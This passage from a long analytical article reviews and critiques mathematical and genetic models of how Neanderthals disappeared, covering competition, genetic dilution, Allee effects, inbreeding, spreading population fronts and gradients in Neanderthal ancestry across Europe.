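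Neves thought even the 1% advantage would have worked too quickly for the Levant, but in western Europe the same calculation fits an advantage better than chance. If 1,000 people are divided equally between the two populations, a 5% advantage eliminates the Neanderthals in about 2,800 years and a 10% advantage in about 1,450. These times almost exactly match the range of estimates for how long the two populations overlapped in France and northern Spain. Chance alone would take ten times as long as a 5% advantage. It could match the speed of that advantage only in a group of about 100 people, so it may well have decided which population held a particular valley, but not which held the whole region.

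Andrea Amadei, Giulia Lin and Simone Fattorini proposed a neutral model in which luck plays almost no part. In *A simple analytical model for Neanderthal disappearance due to genetic dilution*, small groups of modern humans repeatedly join Neanderthal tribes and have children with them. Each tribe stays the same size, and in each round newcomers replace a fraction χ of its adults of reproductive age. The Neanderthal share of the tribe's genes after *j* rounds is:

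(1 − χ)^*j*

They counted replacement as complete when 99% of people had inherited the modern human version of a given gene from both parents. At that point, the Neanderthal share of the genes is about 0.5%. If newcomers arrive every 50 to 150 years and make up between 0.8% and 8% of the tribe each time, replacement takes 10,000 to 30,000 years.

However many newcomers arrive in each round of migration, a tribe has to take in a little over five times its own number of adults before replacement is complete. In the model, the newcomers come from a modern human population so large that it never runs out. With a round every 50 years, they would have to replace almost 9% of each tribe per round for the replacement to finish in 2,900 years, and 17% for it to finish in 1,400 years.

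Genetic evidence is a more serious problem for this model. Halfway through the process, the average tribe would have only about 7% Neanderthal genes, so most late Neanderthals should have had many recent modern human ancestors. None of the late Neanderthals with usable nuclear DNA had any. Amadei and colleagues suggest that people who can still be identified as Neanderthals at that date came from rare, isolated tribes. That might explain a few of those sampled, but probably not all. Amadei and colleagues describe their neutral model as a lower limit on how fast genes could be replaced, and do not claim that dilution was the only cause.

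### Is one-way migration a numerical advantage?

Shultz and colleagues argue that assuming one-way migration tacitly gives modern humans an advantage in fitness. They ask why, if the two populations were equal, modern humans could settle in Neanderthal territory but Neanderthals couldn't settle in Africa. They have the same doubt about assuming that modern humans started with a larger population, because they find it hard to see how equally fit populations could have become so unequal in size.

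Their first objection is valid. Kolodny and Feldman assume one-way migration because nobody has found Neanderthals in Africa, but that absence is part of what needs explaining. Deserts or distance might have kept Neanderthals out, but they would also have hindered modern humans going the other way. However, the model doesn't need this assumption if Africa had many more bands. With ten times as many, the odds still favor modern humans by nearly 100 to 1 when migration runs both ways.

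The second objection is weaker. Africa is about three times the size of Europe, and ice and cold made much of Europe uninhabitable. Africa could therefore have held more people even if a modern human band needed as much land as a Neanderthal one. In that case the difference in numbers would come from geography, and a modern human band would have no advantage over a Neanderthal band competing for the same valley.

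One-way migration is therefore a numerical advantage, though counting camps would not reveal it. Modern humans could be a small minority in Europe for almost the whole process and still be certain to replace Neanderthals, because they had a source of migrants outside Europe and Neanderthals had none. If migration went both ways, the outcome depended on the size of the whole population on each side, including modern humans who lived thousands of kilometres from the nearest Neanderthal.

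The evidence for a continuing stream of migrants from Africa is thin. The earliest modern humans sequenced in Eurasia all had Neanderthal DNA, whereas groups arriving directly from Africa should have had little or none. Europe's settlers more probably came from a population already living in Asia. In reply to a similar objection, Kolodny and Feldman argue that if migrants were rare or Europe held few bands, all the later inhabitants could descend from a single band, and the record would show only one migration. But if migrants were rare, the wait for a successful migration would be longer, and that wait is already the hardest part of the model to fit into the history of Europe.

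## Could small Neanderthal populations have died out by themselves?

Kolodny and Feldman's model keeps every territory in Europe occupied, so Neanderthals can lose one only to another band. Real populations can also shrink and leave land empty. *Inbreeding, Allee effects and stochasticity* (Vaesen, Scherjon and colleagues, 2019) tested whether Neanderthals could have disappeared this way with no modern humans present.

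Conservation biologists associate three dangers with small populations. Relatives are more likely to have children together, and inbreeding lowers those children's chance of survival. People may also have fewer children because there are too few partners and helpers nearby, which ecologists call an Allee effect. Chance variation in births, deaths and sex ratio, known as demographic stochasticity, may not average out. If ten children grow up in a band, there is an 11% chance that at least eight are of the same sex, whereas a split that lopsided practically never happens among 200 children.

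### Two models without modern humans

The first model, like that of Degioanni and colleagues, uses a table of survival and birth rates to track the number of women and girls of each age from year to year. Once the mix of ages stops changing, the population multiplies by the same factor every year. If that factor is below 1, the population eventually dies out. Vaesen and colleagues took survival rates from a standard life table that resembles those of recent hunter-gatherers, and assumed one birth every three years. This gave a factor of 1.008, or growth of 0.8% a year.

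The matrix leaves out chance, so Vaesen and colleagues also used VORTEX, a program that wildlife biologists use to estimate the risk to endangered species. It tracks every individual and determines at random each year who has a child, the child's sex, and who dies. The simulated populations started with 50, 100, 500, 1,000 or 5,000 people. For each danger, the researchers ran ten simulations of 10,000 years each. They looked for the weakest effect that eliminated the population in at least one run, and the weakest that eliminated it in all ten.

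Both models use birth and death rates from modern humans, so they don't assume that Neanderthals were inferior. But ten runs are very few. If the true risk of extinction were 20%, there would still be an 11% chance of seeing no extinctions.

### Inbreeding

Many harmful mutations do damage only when a child inherits the same one from both parents, which is most likely when the parents are related. Vaesen and colleagues measured the burden of these mutations in lethal equivalents, roughly the number of mutations a person carries that would kill a child who inherited two copies. Estimates for modern humans range from 0.58 to 3.2. By the usual formula, each lethal equivalent adds about three percentage points to the death rate of first cousins' children, so at the top of the range about 10 more of every 100 such children would die.

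Within this range, inbreeding alone threatened only the populations that started with 50 people. Vaesen and colleagues conclude that inbreeding is unlikely to have eliminated the Neanderthals. Even if the Neanderthals had lived in 100 isolated bands of 50, every band would have had to die out, and each had about a one in ten chance of doing so.

The flaw in that argument is that the simulated bands started at 50 but had land that could hold 5,000. At the model's usual growth rate of 0.76% a year, a band of 50 reaches 500 in about 300 years and is then out of danger. A real band hemmed in by neighbours or poor land might have stayed at 50 for thousands of years, becoming steadily more inbred. The result is good evidence that a small group can escape inbreeding if it has room to grow, but it provides little evidence about groups that stayed small.

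### Too few people

Allee effects had a much larger influence. Vaesen and colleagues used this equation:

E = (p₀/100) × N/(N + A)

E is the percentage of women who give birth each year in a population of N people. p₀ is what that percentage would be if low numbers didn't reduce births, and A is the strength of the Allee effect. When N equals A, women give birth half as often as they would without the effect.

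With p₀ set at 33, 33% of women give birth each year, or each woman gives birth about once every three years. In a population of 1,000 with an A of 301, N/(N + A) is about 0.77, which lowers the share to 25% and lengthens the birth interval to four years. All ten runs with these values ended in extinction. Even with an A of 200, which gives an interval of 3.6 years, the population was at risk.

Adding inbreeding made little difference except in the smallest populations. At 3.2 lethal equivalents, it reduced the strength of the Allee effect needed to endanger small populations, but it did not do so for populations of 500. At lower values, it made a difference for populations of 50 but not for those of 100.

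Anthropologists have recorded average birth intervals of 2.3 to 5.4 years among recent hunter-gatherers. The intervals that led to extinction in the simulations were within this range for every starting population size, so Vaesen and colleagues conclude that Allee effects were probably a key cause of the Neanderthals' disappearance, and perhaps a sufficient one. They add that they may have understated the danger, since small groups could also lose more infants when fewer people are available to hunt and help with childcare.

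But the four-year interval between births mostly reflects the death rates in the life table. In the matrix model, even a population of 70,000 dies out if the interval reaches 3.84 years, because births no longer replace deaths. Recent hunter-gatherers with four-year intervals have not all died out, presumably because more of their children survive. They show that such intervals are possible, but not that low numbers caused them among Neanderthals.

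The equation also implies a tipping point. If births no longer cover deaths once the interval between births exceeds 3.84 years, a population can grow only if it has more than about 3.6 times A members, or about 1,075 people when A is 301. A population of 1,000 shrinks, and its birth interval lengthens to 4.8 years at 500 people and 12 years at 100. A population of 1,200 with the same abilities and land grows until it fills that land.

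Eliminating a larger population therefore takes a much stronger Allee effect. A would have to be about 1,400 to eliminate 5,000 people, the lowest published estimate for all Neanderthals, and nearly 20,000 to eliminate 70,000, the highest estimate. At the higher value of A, a population of 20,000 would have children only half as often as normal because its members had trouble finding partners or help. This is believable only if they were scattered in groups that rarely met.

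An equally strong effect would have endangered modern humans. Schmidt and Zimmermann put the Aurignacian population of western and central Europe at about 1,500. With an A of 1,400, each woman in that population would have given birth once every 5.8 years, and the population would have died out too. Modern humans could have escaped this if their groups were in closer contact with one another, or if people kept arriving from elsewhere. Either would have given them an advantage over Neanderthals that did not depend on individual ability. Vaesen and colleagues likewise suggest that the distribution and movement of modern human groups might explain their success.

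### Settling in between

Vaesen and colleagues suggest that modern humans may have contributed to the extinction without competing for food. By settling between Neanderthal groups, they would have made it harder for Neanderthals to move around and find partners in other groups. The groups would then have become smaller and more isolated, and so more vulnerable to inbreeding, Allee effects and bad luck.

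The Allee equation shows how this could work. Suppose A is 150 and 1,000 Neanderthals are all in contact. Women give birth about every three and a half years, and the population grows. If newcomers split it into two groups of 500 that never meet, the interval between births rises to 3.9 years and both groups start to shrink, even though nobody has been killed or gone hungry.

Modern humans could have separated Neanderthal groups from one another only where they were numerous enough. Interbreeding would have reduced the effect of this separation, since some Neanderthals could have found partners among the newcomers, although their children might then have grown up as modern humans. Neanderthals could often have used the land between their groups, so in practice the effect of separation is hard to distinguish from that of competition for territory.

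### Inbreeding in bones

The best skeletal evidence of inbreeding comes from El Sidrón, a cave in northern Spain where archaeologists found the remains of 13 closely related Neanderthals from about 49,000 years ago. Ríos, Kivell and colleagues (2019), in *Skeletal Anomalies in The Neandertal Family of El Sidrón (Spain)*, examined 1,674 bones and teeth and counted 17 anomalies that the individuals were probably born with. Four of the Neanderthals had a gap in the bony ring of the top neck vertebra. A gap at the front of the ring occurs in about 0.1% of modern humans, and one at the back in 0.7–3.8%. Three of the seven surviving scaphoids, which are wrist bones, had a projection that occurs in at most about 3% of modern humans. Other anomalies included a kneecap in three parts and a malformed foot.

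Ríos and colleagues regard this as strong evidence of inbreeding, and suggest that the group could represent the beginning of the Neanderthals' demographic collapse. The first conclusion is reasonable, but one family's bones are far too little evidence for the second. Close relatives can share an unusual trait because they inherited it from the same grandparent, so four cases in one family are not four independent signs of poor health in the population.

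Most of the anomalies may also have been harmless. People today usually learn that they have a gap in the top vertebra only when a doctor examines them for something else. Ríos and colleagues say the idea that the family had a genetic syndrome is speculative. One adult had an unusually narrow nasal passage and a cyst around a retained milk tooth, but apparently coped by chewing on the other side and probably treated the infection with medicinal substances.

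Among modern humans, the share of children who die before reproductive age is about 3.5 percentage points higher when the parents are first cousins, and studies have not found that such couples have fewer children. If half of all Neanderthal children normally reached adulthood, and every couple were first cousins, the extra deaths would reduce the number of new adults by 7% per generation. A population able to grow by 22% per generation could make up that loss. But if a competitor took the spare food, the 7% loss would exceed the roughly 5% per generation needed for replacement in 5,000 years.

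### Harmful mutations

Harmful mutations can also become common in a population that stays small for a long time, even when parents are not closely related. The rule that chance outweighs differences in the number of surviving children smaller than about 1/N applies to these mutations too. The limit is about 0.04% for an effective population of 2,600 Neanderthals and 0.01% for one of 10,000 modern humans. A mutation that reduces the number of surviving children by 0.03% could therefore become common among Neanderthals almost as easily as a harmless one, while selection would gradually remove it from the modern human population.

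In 2016, Kelley Harris and Rasmus Nielsen simulated how harmful mutations built up in Neanderthals, using data on mutation rates and the histories of the Neanderthal and modern human populations. According to Genes to Genomes, the Genetics Society of America's blog, they estimated that these mutations made Neanderthals at least 40% less likely than modern humans to pass on their genes. In *Q&A: Where did the Neanderthals go?* (2017), Harris and Nielsen suggest that genetic disease caused by inbreeding may have shrunk the population further and led to still more harmful mutations.

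The 40% can't be the difference between the two populations' growth rates while both lived in Europe. If Neanderthals had left 40% fewer surviving children in every generation, modern humans would have gone from 1% to 99% of the total in about 18 generations, or 450 years, but the shortest estimate of the overlap in France and northern Spain is 1,400 years. Neanderthals had also survived for hundreds of thousands of years, so they normally had enough children to sustain their numbers despite whatever burden they carried.

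The size of the burden also depends on how the mutations combine. Juric, Aeschbacher and Coop (2016), in *The Strength of Selection against Neanderthal Introgression*, illustrate this with about 7,000 harmful mutations that each reduce fitness by 0.04%. If the effects multiply, a child with one Neanderthal and one modern human parent would be 94% less fit than a modern human. The loss could be far smaller if some mutations did less harm in the presence of others. A study of genes linked to recessive disorders, cited by Ríos and colleagues, found no strong evidence that these disorders contributed much to the extinction.

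Modern DNA offers some support for the idea that Neanderthal genes were a disadvantage. People today have less Neanderthal DNA in and around important genes than if it were spread at random, as expected if selection had removed it. Harris and Nielsen calculate that the Neanderthal share of the gene pool could have fallen from about 10% soon after interbreeding to the present 2–3%. Such a fall would remove one difficulty with the idea that modern humans outnumbered Neanderthals ten to one and simply absorbed them. But it isn't independent evidence for that ratio, and it doesn't explain why the late Neanderthals sampled so far have no recent modern human ancestors.

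Harris and Nielsen also cite a study of 51 ancient modern humans in which Neanderthal ancestry declined between 45,000 and 7,000 years ago. *Limits of long-term selection against Neandertal introgression* later found no significant decline from about 45,000 years ago to the present. This removes evidence they had presented as strong, but it does not refute their account, because they expected selection to remove most of the harmful mutations within a few generations of interbreeding, before most of the people in these studies lived.

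Evidence from the late Neanderthals of the Meuse Basin doesn't support a genetic collapse. The Institute of Natural Sciences' *No signs of genetic poverty among the last Neandertals of North-Western Europe* (2026) reports no evidence that harmful mutations were increasing in late Neanderthals. Benjamin Peter, one of the researchers, told Day that the population "does not seem to be dying out". In a comment published by Science Media Centre Spain, an expert says the result counts against low genetic diversity as a continent-wide cause of extinction, but that researchers still need data from other regions. The Meuse Neanderthals could still have been vulnerable to things that leave no trace in DNA, such as a run of bad winters.

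A heavy but steady burden of harmful mutations can't explain why the Neanderthals disappeared when they did. But it could have become decisive once modern humans, with a lighter burden, arrived and competed for the same food. In that case, the Neanderthals' long history of small numbers would have given modern humans a biological advantage, and the Neanderthals would not have died out by themselves.

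### Why after 400,000 years?

Vaesen and colleagues cite genetic estimates that about 400,000 years ago the Neanderthals' effective population was only 3,000 to 3,900, and that it stayed at that level almost until they went extinct. If such numbers were dangerously low, the Neanderthals should have died out much earlier.

They reply that small populations can survive for a long time before dying out by chance. Droughts and diseases among prey make some years worse than others, but good conditions in one place often make up for bad ones elsewhere. Births, deaths, sex ratios and weather very rarely all go wrong in every group for long enough to eliminate a whole population, though given enough time they will. In BBC Science Focus' *Neanderthals may have died out without help from modern humans*, Vaesen says the cause might have been merely "a stroke of bad demographic luck".

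A low risk of extinction explains how a small population could last, but it makes the timing of the Neanderthals' disappearance an unlikely coincidence. If the risk was low enough to give them an even chance of lasting 400,000 years, their chance of dying out in any given 5,000 years was less than 1%. Yet they disappeared within a few thousand years of modern humans spreading through Europe. Currie and Meneganzin add that the Denisovans disappeared in roughly the same period, though their population history was somewhat less unfavourable.

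Mountain gorillas also show that small numbers need not lead to extinction. Currie and Meneganzin note that they have survived for thousands of generations with small populations and little genetic diversity. Gorillas may limit inbreeding by leaving the group they were born in, and the recent fall in their numbers probably has more to do with poaching and the loss of habitat to people. The Neanderthals' history can be read in the same way. Their way of life could sustain a small population while they had no competitors, but it was no longer enough soon after modern humans arrived.

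Vaesen and colleagues allow modern humans a role, but describe it as speeding up an extinction that would probably have happened eventually anyway. Almost any small population will probably die out given enough time, so this doesn't make low numbers the main reason that the Neanderthals disappeared 40,000 years ago rather than 200,000 years earlier or later.

### Can numbers be a separate cause?

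*An emerging consensus in palaeoanthropology* (Vaesen, Dusseldorp and Brandt, 2021) reports a survey in which 216 researchers rated how much various factors had contributed to the Neanderthals' disappearance, on a scale from 0 to 6. Demographic factors averaged 3.41, environmental factors 3.08 and competition with modern humans 2.40. Vaesen and colleagues concluded that most specialists regard demography as the principal cause.

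Currie and Meneganzin point out that this lead comes entirely from one item, population size, which scored 4.44. Without it, the demographic average falls to 2.96, below the environmental one. It is also unclear what respondents meant by choosing population size, since in every extinction the population falls to zero. Allee effects, which had the largest effect in the 2019 models, scored only 2.74, and 17% of respondents said they didn't know.

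They mainly object to treating demography as a separate cause. They accept that numbers made a difference, but not that population size could have changed while the environment and competition stayed the same. They compare this to the Black Death, which spread quickly because Europeans lived close together. Crowding and the growth of towns both mattered, but not as independent causes, since people were crowded because they lived in towns.

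They apply the same reasoning to the models. In Kolodny and Feldman's model, more migrants leave Africa because it has room for more bands, which is a fact about the environment. There must also have been a reason why the groups studied by Vaesen and colleagues were small. Perhaps repeated cold periods reduced the population and it never fully recovered, or the Neanderthals' way of life could support only small groups. Leaving out such causes amounts to saying that the Neanderthals died out because their numbers fell.

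Currie and Meneganzin allow one exception, pure bad luck in births and deaths. Harris and Nielsen's work shows that a demographic explanation need not be neutral. In their explanation, small population size made Neanderthals less fit than modern humans.

They also object to the way Vaesen and colleagues, and Kolodny and Feldman, treat demographic models as the null hypothesis, the default that other explanations must first disprove. In an experiment, the null hypothesis is that an apparent effect is only noise, whereas a model of Neanderthal extinction is a rival explanation with its own assumptions, such as the value of A. It isn't obviously simpler than a model that relies only on climate, and there is good reason to think that climate and competition affected Neanderthals in any case.

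However, Currie and Meneganzin tie numbers too closely to the environment and competition. With an A of 301, a population of 1,000 dies out while one of 1,200 survives, even if their land, abilities and competitors are identical. The first might be smaller because of a hard winter several generations earlier. That winter would be an environmental cause, but it would lead to extinction only because the population was already close to the tipping point.

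Several of the modellers' claims hold despite this criticism. Small, isolated groups face a greater risk of extinction, so an explanation that ignores population size is incomplete. Vaesen and colleagues have also shown that Neanderthals could have died out even if they were individually as capable as modern humans, provided Allee effects were strong enough. Their claim that extinction was likely even without modern humans is much weaker, because nobody has measured A for either species.

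## How the boundary between two populations moves across a map

Modern humans entered Europe from the southeast and had to cross the whole continent to reach the Neanderthals of France and Spain. Most models that treat Europe as one place leave out the time this took. Adding a map to a model accounts for that time and changes which population sizes affect the outcome.

### The speed of a front

The standard equation for a spreading population combines growth with random movement. The growth rate *r* is the rate per year on nearly empty land. The diffusion coefficient *D* measures how far people move. If children settle in random directions from their parents' home, *D* is the average squared distance of the move divided by four times the length of a generation. The edge of the population, called the front, then advances at a steady speed of about:

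2√(*rD*)

Kumata and colleagues use a *D* of 10 square kilometres a year, which means a typical move of 32 kilometres per 25-year generation. This is about the radius of the territory that Schmidt and Zimmermann calculated for one Aurignacian group in southwestern France. If the population can grow by 0.8% a year, the front advances 0.57 kilometres a year and takes about 5,300 years to cover 3,000 kilometres, roughly the distance from Istanbul to northwestern Spain. For comparison, Fort (2025) finds in *Tendencies in the Tempo of Prehistoric Agricultural Expansions* that most inland expansions of early farmers moved at about 1 kilometre a year.

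The crossing takes 5,300 years if the land is empty. If Neanderthals already fill the land, *r* must be the rate at which a few newcomers would increase among them. The rates in the table come from the Lotka–Volterra equations, with a maximum growth rate of 0.8% a year. The last column gives the value of *D* that would shorten the crossing to 5,000 years.

| Land ahead of the front | Newcomers' growth per year | Speed (km per year) | Years to cover 3,000 km | *D* needed for 5,000 years |
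|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | 0.80% | 0.57 | 5,300 | 11 |
| Neanderthals who share half of the newcomers' food, equal carrying capacities | 0.40% | 0.40 | 7,500 | 23 |
| Neanderthals with the same diet, modern human capacity 26% higher | 0.17% | 0.26 | 11,700 | 55 |
| Neanderthals with the same diet, modern human capacity 5% higher | 0.04% | 0.12 | 24,300 | 236 |

A carrying capacity 26% higher than that of Neanderthals is enough for modern humans to replace them in a single region in 5,000 years, but the boundary between the two populations would take more than 10,000 years to cross the continent.

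Flores added diffusion to his competition model in 1998 and estimated the boundary's speed as √(4*D*(α − *s*β)), where α is the birth rate when food is plentiful and *s*β is the modern human death rate. This is the same formula, with α − *s*β as the growth rate on empty land. He reported that his simulations agreed with it. But the modern human population can't grow that fast where Neanderthals have already filled the land. Its growth rate there is the difference between the two death rates in his model, which is at most 0.02% a year. At that rate, with a *D* of 10, the boundary would move only 0.09 kilometres a year and take about 34,000 years to make the crossing.

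Flores returned to the subject in *Diffusion coefficient of modern humans outcompeting Neanderthals* (2011). Nobody can observe how far Ice Age people moved in a generation, but researchers can estimate it from the speed of the front. The diffusion coefficient *D*, which reflects that distance, equals the speed squared divided by four times the newcomers' growth rate. The growth rate is also unknown, so a front that crossed Europe in 5,000 years could consist of people with a large advantage who settled about 35 kilometres from their parents, or of people with a tiny advantage who typically moved 150 kilometres.

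Movement also need not be random. *Dispersal time for ancient human migrations* (2007) combines diffusion with straight-line travel, and its estimated time for the Neanderthal replacement agrees well with the archaeological dates. People who followed a coast or a river valley could have spread much faster than the table suggests.

### Numbers at the front

In the formula, the front's speed doesn't depend on the size or density of the population behind it. At a *D* of 10, a family line typically takes about 25,000 years to drift 1,000 kilometres, so people that far back can't help those at the front. In each valley, the resident Neanderthals compete with the few newcomers who arrive from nearby.

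In *Modern Humans Did Not Admix with Neanderthals during Their Range Expansion*, Currat and Excoffier (2004) simulated the spread of modern humans across Europe. They divided Europe, the Near East and North Africa into squares of 50 by 50 kilometres, each with room for 40 modern human women or 10 Neanderthal women. A quarter of the women moved to a neighbouring square in each generation. The expansion began from a single square near the present border between Jordan and Saudi Arabia, and they chose settings that let it cross Europe in about 500 generations, or 12,500 years.

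In one version, modern humans started with 14,000 women instead of 40. This did not reduce the Neanderthal contribution to the later gene pool, because the newcomers still met Neanderthals one square at a time. Modern humans were a minority when they entered each square and became a majority only by multiplying there. The fourfold difference in carrying capacity determined the outcome and produced the larger modern human population.

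In most versions of the model, the two populations shared a given square on the map for only 6 to 12 generations, rising to 21 to 37 in the two versions that allowed more Neanderthals. An overlap of thousands of years across a continent can therefore be made up of local overlaps of a few centuries, which radiocarbon dates from this period can hardly detect.

### Two waves

The population behind the front matters more if people need a certain density to maintain their skills. In *Ecocultural range-expansion scenarios for the replacement or assimilation of Neanderthals*, Wakano, Gilpin and colleagues (2018) extended the culture model of Gilpin, Feldman and Aoki to include geographic space. They focused especially on the case where the two species had equal cognitive abilities and the same basic growth rates. They found that modern humans could advance in two waves.

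In the first wave, modern humans move in at low density and with few skilled people. Their numbers can grow because their diet differs somewhat from the Neanderthals', which leaves them some food. The two populations then live side by side. The second wave begins where modern humans have become numerous enough to support an advanced culture. People moving out of this dense area raise the density next door above the threshold, which raises the carrying capacity there, and the process repeats in the next area. In the replacement scenario, the Neanderthals disappear as this wave passes. With other settings, modern humans assimilate them.

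Kumata and colleagues give example speeds of 0.96 kilometres a year for the first wave and 0.20 for the second. The second is slower because a few pioneers can't drive it forward by multiplying. Where population density is below the threshold, it tends to fall back to the lower level, and only continued arrivals from behind the front can raise it above the threshold.

Wakano (2023), in *Mathematical modelling and analysis of cultural and behavioral changes*, matches each wave to a set of stone tools. The first wave corresponds to the spread of the Emiran style from the Levant, which became the Bachokirian and Bohunician of eastern and central Europe about 48,000 years ago. The second corresponds to the spread of the Early Ahmarian, also from the Levant, which became the Protoaurignacian of western Europe about 42,000 years ago. Wakano argues that the first wave's tools differ little from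 Neanderthal ones, as expected if the new tools did not let the land support more people, while the second wave's tools differ much more.

*Delayed increase in stone tool cutting-edge productivity at the Middle-Upper Paleolithic transition* (2024) supports part of this. Kadowaki, Wakano and colleagues measured the cutting edges of more than 5,000 pieces from five sites in southern Jordan. The amount of edge per gram of stone was lowest in the style that includes the Emiran and rose markedly only with the small bladelets of the Ahmarian, which fits the proposed order of events. But getting more edge from a stone does not necessarily feed more people, and Kadowaki and colleagues warn against treating it as a measure of progress. Large, heavy pieces give less edge at first but can be resharpened many times.

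The match between waves and tools has weaknesses. In the example with equal abilities, modern humans of the first wave become as numerous as the Neanderthals around them, so their sites should be about as common as Neanderthal sites. The first wave would have covered some 5,800 kilometres in the 6,000 years before the second, enough to reach the Atlantic, but France has no accepted modern human sites from most of that time, unless modern humans made the Châtelperronian.

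The equations also treat modern humans as one population, so people of the first wave should be among the ancestors of the second. But DNA shows that the people of Bacho Kiro, the site that gives the Bachokirian its name, did not contribute to later Europeans. The model does not include the possibility that the first wave died out in many places before the second arrived.

The second wave is also too slow. At 0.20 kilometres a year, it would take nearly 15,000 years to cover 3,000 kilometres, assuming the population can grow by 4.6% a year, doubling every 15 years. With growth of 0.8% a year, it would take about 35,000 years. Kumata and colleagues offer their values only as an illustration, and a lower density threshold or longer moves would speed the wave up. But the model explains a rapid spread of the Protoaurignacian only if the threshold or the length of moves differed greatly from the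 example.

Wakano and Kadowaki (2020), in *Application of the ecocultural range expansion model to modern human dispersals*, extended the model to Asia and allowed an advanced culture to arise in several places there. They count a culture as advanced if it raises the carrying capacity in any way, including through skills for living in forests or by the sea. This broad definition makes the model flexible but harder to refute, because almost any new skill could count as the second wave unless separate evidence is required that population density rose.

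### Narrow passages

Because the second wave depends on population density, geography can stop it. Kumata and colleagues simulated two large areas joined by a narrow corridor with impassable sides. The first wave always passed through. The second moved at its normal speed inside the corridor but slowed at the exit, where people spread out sideways as well as forwards. If this lowered their density too far, the advanced culture couldn't take hold on the other side.

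In one example, the second wave paused for about 1,100 years at the end of a corridor 44 kilometres wide before continuing, but it stopped permanently at the end of a corridor 29 kilometres wide. The corridor's length and the shape of the area before it made almost no difference.

An approximate formula explains the critical width. A front that curves outwards moves more slowly than a straight one, by *D* divided by the radius of the curve. At the exit, that radius is about the width of the corridor, so the wave should stop if the corridor is narrower than *D* divided by the wave's normal speed. For a wave moving at 0.12 kilometres a year, this gives 83 kilometres, close to the 80 in the simulations. For the faster wave in the main example, it gives 49 kilometres, well above the simulated 29, because the transition zone at the front is too wide relative to the corridor for the formula to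 work well.

Kumata and colleagues suggest two real cases. Ahmarian bladelets spread from the Levant into the Sinai Peninsula but not into northeastern Africa, although similar tools reached the Caucasus and Europe. In Iberia, early Aurignacian sites are common along the northern coast but sparse and disputed south of the Ebro, beyond the mountains. Neanderthals may have survived longer in the south, though archaeologists disagree about the dates.

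In the simulations, the boundary would stop at Sinai only with some settings. The Isthmus of Suez is about 120 kilometres wide, far more than the critical width of 29 kilometres. But the critical width increases when populations grow more slowly. At 0.8% growth a year, it is 71 kilometres in the main example and about 190 with the higher density threshold that produces the slower wave. Desert may also have narrowed the strip where people could live. However, real mountains and deserts let some people through, which would make a complete stop less likely than in the simulations.

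If a barrier held back the second wave in Iberia, modern humans with a simple culture should have been living among the Neanderthals beyond it. Finding them would be much better evidence for the model than a gap in the distribution of bladelets, which could also mean that no modern humans had arrived.

### Neanderthal DNA as a record of the expansion

Tools can show where a front stopped, and DNA preserves traces of what happened as it moved. Even rare interbreeding at a moving front can have a large effect on the newcomers' DNA. Suppose the founders of each new square include one daughter of a Neanderthal woman for every nine other women. Then 10% of the mitochondrial DNA in the first square will be Neanderthal. This DNA multiplies as the group grows, and people from the first square then settle the next one, where one in ten founding women is again the daughter of a Neanderthal woman. After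 20 squares, only 12% of the mitochondrial DNA is still modern human (0.9^20 ≈ 0.12).

In Currat and Excoffier's main simulation, one successful mating per ten squares made 38% of present-day European mitochondrial DNA Neanderthal. Two matings per square raised the share above 95%. When they let each new group reach full size immediately, so that Neanderthal lines no longer multiplied with a growing population, two matings per square produced a Neanderthal share of only 5%.

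No living European is known to have Neanderthal mitochondrial DNA. Currat and Excoffier calculated from this that there were at most 34 to 120 successful matings in the whole of Europe, and concluded that the two populations were probably separate species, almost unable to have fertile children together. Researchers later found Neanderthal DNA in the rest of the genome, which showed that the populations had interbred, contrary to the title of Currat and Excoffier's paper. The paper had mentioned that selection could have removed Neanderthal mitochondrial DNA but not other Neanderthal genes.

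Currat and Excoffier (2011), in *Strong reproductive isolation between humans and Neanderthals*, repeated the analysis using the 2–3% of Neanderthal ancestry then known from people outside Africa, and found it compatible with an interbreeding rate below 2%. According to a report quoted by Khan (2011), in *Neandertal introgression and admixture*, even a 5% chance of successful interbreeding would have made most of the human genome Neanderthal. *Hypothesis: A modern human range expansion ~300,000 years ago explains Neandertal origins* applies the same mechanism to an earlier period, and proposes that an expanding population absorbed so many local genes that its descendants became Neanderthals.

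The neutral model of Neves and Serva produced a low share of Neanderthal DNA without an expansion, so a low share alone is not evidence of one. An expansion should also leave a gradient, with more Neanderthal DNA farther from where it began, because modern humans who travelled farther had more chances to interbreed.

### The three-population simulation

In *Tracing Neanderthal ancestry patterns through successive population expansions in Europe*, Tsoupas, Quilodrán and colleagues (2026) tested this with 715 ancient genomes, 102 from hunter-gatherers and 613 from early farmers. Neanderthal ancestry averaged 2.42% in the hunter-gatherers and 2.08% in the farmers. In both groups it rose slightly from southeast to northwest. Among the hunter-gatherers the increase was about 17% over 3,000 kilometres, which would take the share from 2.2% to 2.6%.

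The simulations followed Neanderthals, the hunter-gatherers who replaced them, and the farmers who later spread from Anatolia. A gradient in Neanderthal DNA formed in the observed direction in 90% of runs when the hunter-gatherers came from the southeast, but in only 3% when they came from Iberia. The gradient fitted best if Neanderthals lived no farther north than about 55°, the latitude of northern England, although the evidence against limits of 60° or 65° was weak. The farmers inherited the gradient by mixing with hunter-gatherers, but had less Neanderthal DNA overall because people in the region they came from had less to begin with.

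In *Tracing the wave of Neanderthal-modern interactions*, Hawks concludes from this group's work that modern humans mixed with Neanderthals nearly to the ends of the Neanderthals' range. This is compatible with the finding by Bossoms Mesa and colleagues that most of the mixing happened outside northwestern Europe. If the share of Neanderthal DNA rose only from 2.2% to 2.6%, people had acquired most of it before they set out across Europe.

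Tsoupas and colleagues estimate that 0.4–0.8% of contacts between Neanderthals and modern humans led to fertile offspring. This was the only rate or population size they could estimate precisely. The estimate is probably lower than the true rate of interbreeding, because the simulations leave out the early loss of Neanderthal DNA through selection.

### What the ancestry says about relative numbers

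The same simulations provide almost no information about how many modern humans there were for each Neanderthal. Tsoupas and colleagues gave each square of 100 by 100 kilometres a fixed effective size of 200 Neanderthals, and let the modern human figure vary from 2 to 10 times that. After comparing the runs with the genomes, they got a range of 2.3 to 9.7. The central 95% of their starting values ran from 2.2 to 9.8, so the DNA hardly narrowed the range. They say they could not estimate this ratio accurately. They also never tried a ratio below 2, so the result can't count as evidence that modern humans were more numerous.

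The absolute numbers are assumptions too. An area the size of France would hold Neanderthals with an effective population size of about 11,000, four times the effective size calculated from the Goyet woman's genome for her whole population. Currat and Excoffier's 2004 settings imply about 880,000 modern humans in Europe and the Middle East, at a density more than 60 times Schmidt and Zimmermann's estimate for the Aurignacian.

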